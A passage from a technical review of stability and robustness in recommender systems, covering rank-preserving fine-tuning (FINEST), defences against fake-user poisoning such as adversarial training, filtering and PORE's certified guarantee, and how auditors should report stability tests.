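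The method is practical for fairly large datasets. It took 9.7 hours on 7.8 million Steam interactions, using a machine with five high-end graphics processors.

### Preserving the first model's mistakes

FINEST takes its reference lists from the same kind of unstable model it is supposed to fix. An earlier workshop version, *Stabilizing Recommendations by Rank-Preserving Fine-Tuning* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges that "ideal" ranked lists are unavailable. If the first training run had used another seed, it would probably have produced different lists of similar accuracy, and FINEST would have preserved those instead.

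Stabilising the recommendations also preserves some wrong ones. BERT4Rec's stabilised lists have a Recall@10 of 0.343, so about two-thirds of its top tens omit the track the listener played next. An operator could build the reference lists from several models trained with different seeds, which would at least avoid preserving the random effects of a single training run.

Oh and colleagues' description of the test doesn't make clear whether the model trained on changed data uses its own reference lists or the original model's. If two models produced different lists at the start and each reinforced its own, their lists should stay different. Yet even without simulated changes, similarity rose from 0.316 to 0.435. The two models therefore probably shared their reference lists, their starting weights or both, in which case the test partly measures how well a new model copies an old one.

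A shop may want a new model to copy last week's lists, but this can conflict with a deletion request. If a customer asks the shop to erase a purchase, the shop might retrain without it but still use reference lists from a model trained on the purchase. FINEST may then carry the purchase's influence into the new model. An auditor should test FINEST once with the same reference lists for every version of the data, and once with lists made separately from each version.

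### Defences designed for attackers

Other defences try to keep a recommender accurate, or keep an attacker's item off its lists, without asking for the same lists as before.

Yue, Zeng and colleagues used adversarial training against substituted histories. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, instead prepares the model for harmful shifts in its own parameters. Training minimises

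L(θ) + λ · max L(θ + Δ), over all Δ no larger than ε,

where L is the ranking error and θ the parameters, including the user and item vectors. The program looks for the small shift that increases the error most, then adjusts the model to rank well despite it. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) varies the strength of the shift according to how vulnerable each user is.

Adversarial poisoning training (APT) adds invented users to the training data, with histories chosen to lower the model's training error and so outweigh the attacker's fake profiles. Oh and colleagues adapted APT to sequential models as a comparison for FINEST. For TiSASRec on LastFM with random deletions, APT reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.297, about the same as further training on randomly changed data and far below FINEST's 0.659. APT is designed to resist attacks, which this test does little to measure.

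Filtering removes suspicious users or gives them less weight. One traditional warning sign is rating deviation from mean agreement:

RDMA = average of |user's rating − item's mean rating| / number of ratings for the item.

If a customer rates a map three stars above its average and the map has four ratings, that rating contributes 3/4, or 0.75, to the customer's score. The same deviation for a tent with 300 ratings contributes 0.01. Fake users tend to have high scores, but the formula doesn't work on a log of clicks, where every interaction has the same value. Newer filters, such as GraphRfi and LoRec, estimate the probability that each user is genuine and multiply that user's training loss by that probability.

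*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) says that filters inevitably exclude normal data. It combines filtering with robust training by having three models improve the data for one another. *VENOMREC* (2026) tested three existing filters against an attack that also alters item content, and none of them eliminated the attack's effect.

### A guarantee against fake users

A recommender that withstands known attacks may still fail against a better one. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead proves that part of a user's list will remain under any attack that adds a limited number of fake users. A recommender is (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of the original top N items stay on the list when an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings those users give.

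PORE trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users. Each recommender votes for an item, and the items with the most votes form the recommendation list. A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose sample includes that user.

Suppose the shop has eleven customers and trains one recommender for every pair of them. Ten pairs include the camper, and their ten votes are:

| Item | Votes |
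|---|---|
| Head torch | 4 |
| Water filter | 3 |
| Rucksack | 2 |
| Map | 1 |

The camper sees the first three items. One fake customer adds one new pair that includes the camper, and therefore one vote. If that vote goes to the map, the map ties with the rucksack and may replace it. The other ten votes can't change, so two of the three items, the head torch and the water filter, are guaranteed to stay.

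That guarantee holds for up to four fake customers. To leave only one of the original three items, an attacker would have to raise two other items to the water filter's three votes. The map needs two more votes and a new item needs three, so this takes five fake customers.

A real service has too many possible samples to train a recommender on each one. Jia and colleagues train 100,000 small recommenders by default and use them to estimate each item's share of the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance that any user's guarantee is wrong. Without an attack, the combined recommender was about as accurate as an ordinary one. On MovieLens-1M, they compared Precision@10, the share of the ten recommended films that the user really chose. The combined recommender scored 0.263 with an item-similarity method and 0.363 with BPR, compared with 0.270 and 0.324 for the ordinary versions.

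The guarantee weakens quickly as fake users are added. With PORE's default samples of 500 from the 6,040 MovieLens-1M users, the theorem allows one fake user to add votes equal to 9% of a real user's original total. Ten fake users could add 137%, although they would have to divide those votes among several items to replace the whole list. Smaller samples reduce this influence but make the recommender less accurate.

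PORE also doesn't guarantee protection against targeted promotion. Even if nine of ten recommended items are certain to stay, the attacker's head torch could still take the tenth place, which may be all the attacker wants. The guarantee covers added users, not deleted purchases or changes to real histories. PORE treats any fake users already in the log as genuine.

### Stable accuracy and stable lists

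The survey formally defines a recommender as robust if its test performance moves, up or down, by no more than a set limit after any change to the data within a chosen size. Adversarial training and filtering aim at this standard, but testing them against a few attacks can't show that they meet it. PORE comes closer because its guarantee can set a minimum accuracy under any attack with up to e fake users, provided the guarantee is applied to the held-out items a user chose instead of the original list. FINEST aims to keep the recommendation lists stable, which the definition doesn't require.

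Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on MIND, a dataset of news reading, using fake users who chose both target and popular items. The table shows the results for matrix factorisation. The last column gives the share of users whose new top item was in their old top 50:

| Defence | Change in NDCG@20 | New top item in old top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90% | 70.6% |
| GraphRfi (filtering) | 2.99% | 61.0% |
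| LLM4Dec (filtering with a language model) | 0.32% | 65.1% |
| APR | 1.43% | 90.2% |
| APT | 3.08% | 66.5% |
| PamaCF (adversarial training) | 2.82% | 96.3% |

Accuracy changed least with LLM4Dec, but its recommendation lists were less stable than the undefended model's. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding or removing users is itself a change to the data. PamaCF's lists were the most stable. Its accuracy changed almost as much as the undefended model's, but the change was a rise, from 0.71 to 0.73 on the paper's scale, which the survey's measure counts the same as a fall.

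Random misclicks produced a similar mismatch. With 10% misclicks, SASRec's NDCG@20 fell by 16.0%. PLD, a method that samples probably genuine clicks more often during training, reduced the drop to 7.9%. But the share of users whose new top item was in their old top 50 rose only from 25.0% to 30.8%. Retraining alone may have caused some of the changes in users' top items, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

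### When lists should change

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that FINEST shouldn't stabilise every list. If a new customer has bought only a tent and a stove, removing the stove ought to change the recommendations. *Embracing Plasticity* (2025) proposes PISA, which measures how far each user's preferences have shifted between groups of items. It keeps steady users' representations close to those in the previous model and lets changing users' representations adapt to recent data. This seems a better goal for a live shop than keeping everyone's list the same.

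*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* handles near-ties by allowing the output to be a set, so that it can include all the items with almost equal scores instead of picking one for the last place. The method is provably stable without assumptions about the data, but a shop with room for only five items still has to choose among the near-tied ones.

Other recent methods work on the final stages of recommendation. *Towards Principled Learning for Re-ranking in Recommender Systems* (2025) trains a reranker, a model that reorders another model's list, to return the same result when two neighbouring items in its input swap places. The reranker can handle small changes in order but can't restore an item that has dropped out of the input.

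*Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability* (2026) uses an anchor to steady noisy scores. In a test on online-course data with moderate noise, raising the anchor's weight from 0 to 0.75 reduced the rate of top-K changes from 0.372 to 0.107. The test changed the scores directly, so it doesn't show how the method would respond to retraining on a changed log.

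### What to report from a stability test

An auditor should report accuracy and list similarity together, before and after the data change, with the range over several seeds. The auditor should also report the similarity between models trained on the same data with different seeds. Accuracy changes should have a plus or minus sign, because the survey's measure would count PamaCF's improvement as a fault.

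It also helps to report how many users gained or lost a correct recommendation, not only the average. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) reported a similar measure after shuffling the items given to a reranker called Jev. With 20 items to rank, the right one moved into or out of the top ten in 26.8% of comparisons. With 200 items, the rate was only 4.8%, largely because most users then had no correct recommendation under any order. Among users who had one under at least one order, accuracy changed for 86% with 20 items and 80% with 200.

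Results by user group can also mislead. If the auditor picks the fifth of users with the least accurate recommendations and measures them again on the same test items, their accuracy will tend to rise even if the recommender has not improved, because some were in that group through bad luck. The auditor can avoid this by forming the groups with one set of held-out interactions and measuring them with another. New customers need a separate group because their recommendation lists have good reason to change.

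Here is what such a report might contain, with invented numbers:

| Users, by earlier accuracy | Recall@10 before / after | Hits lost / gained | Jaccard, changed data and same seed | Jaccard, same data and new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 0.82 / 0.82 | 2% / 2% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Middle three-fifths | 0.35 / 0.35 | 8% / 8% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Lowest fifth | 0.06 / 0.03 | 4% / 1% | 0.21 | 0.38 |

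The lowest fifth lost half its correct recommendations, although overall recall fell only from 0.386 to 0.380, a drop an operator might reasonably ignore. The lowest fifth's lists also changed much more than they would with a new seed alone.
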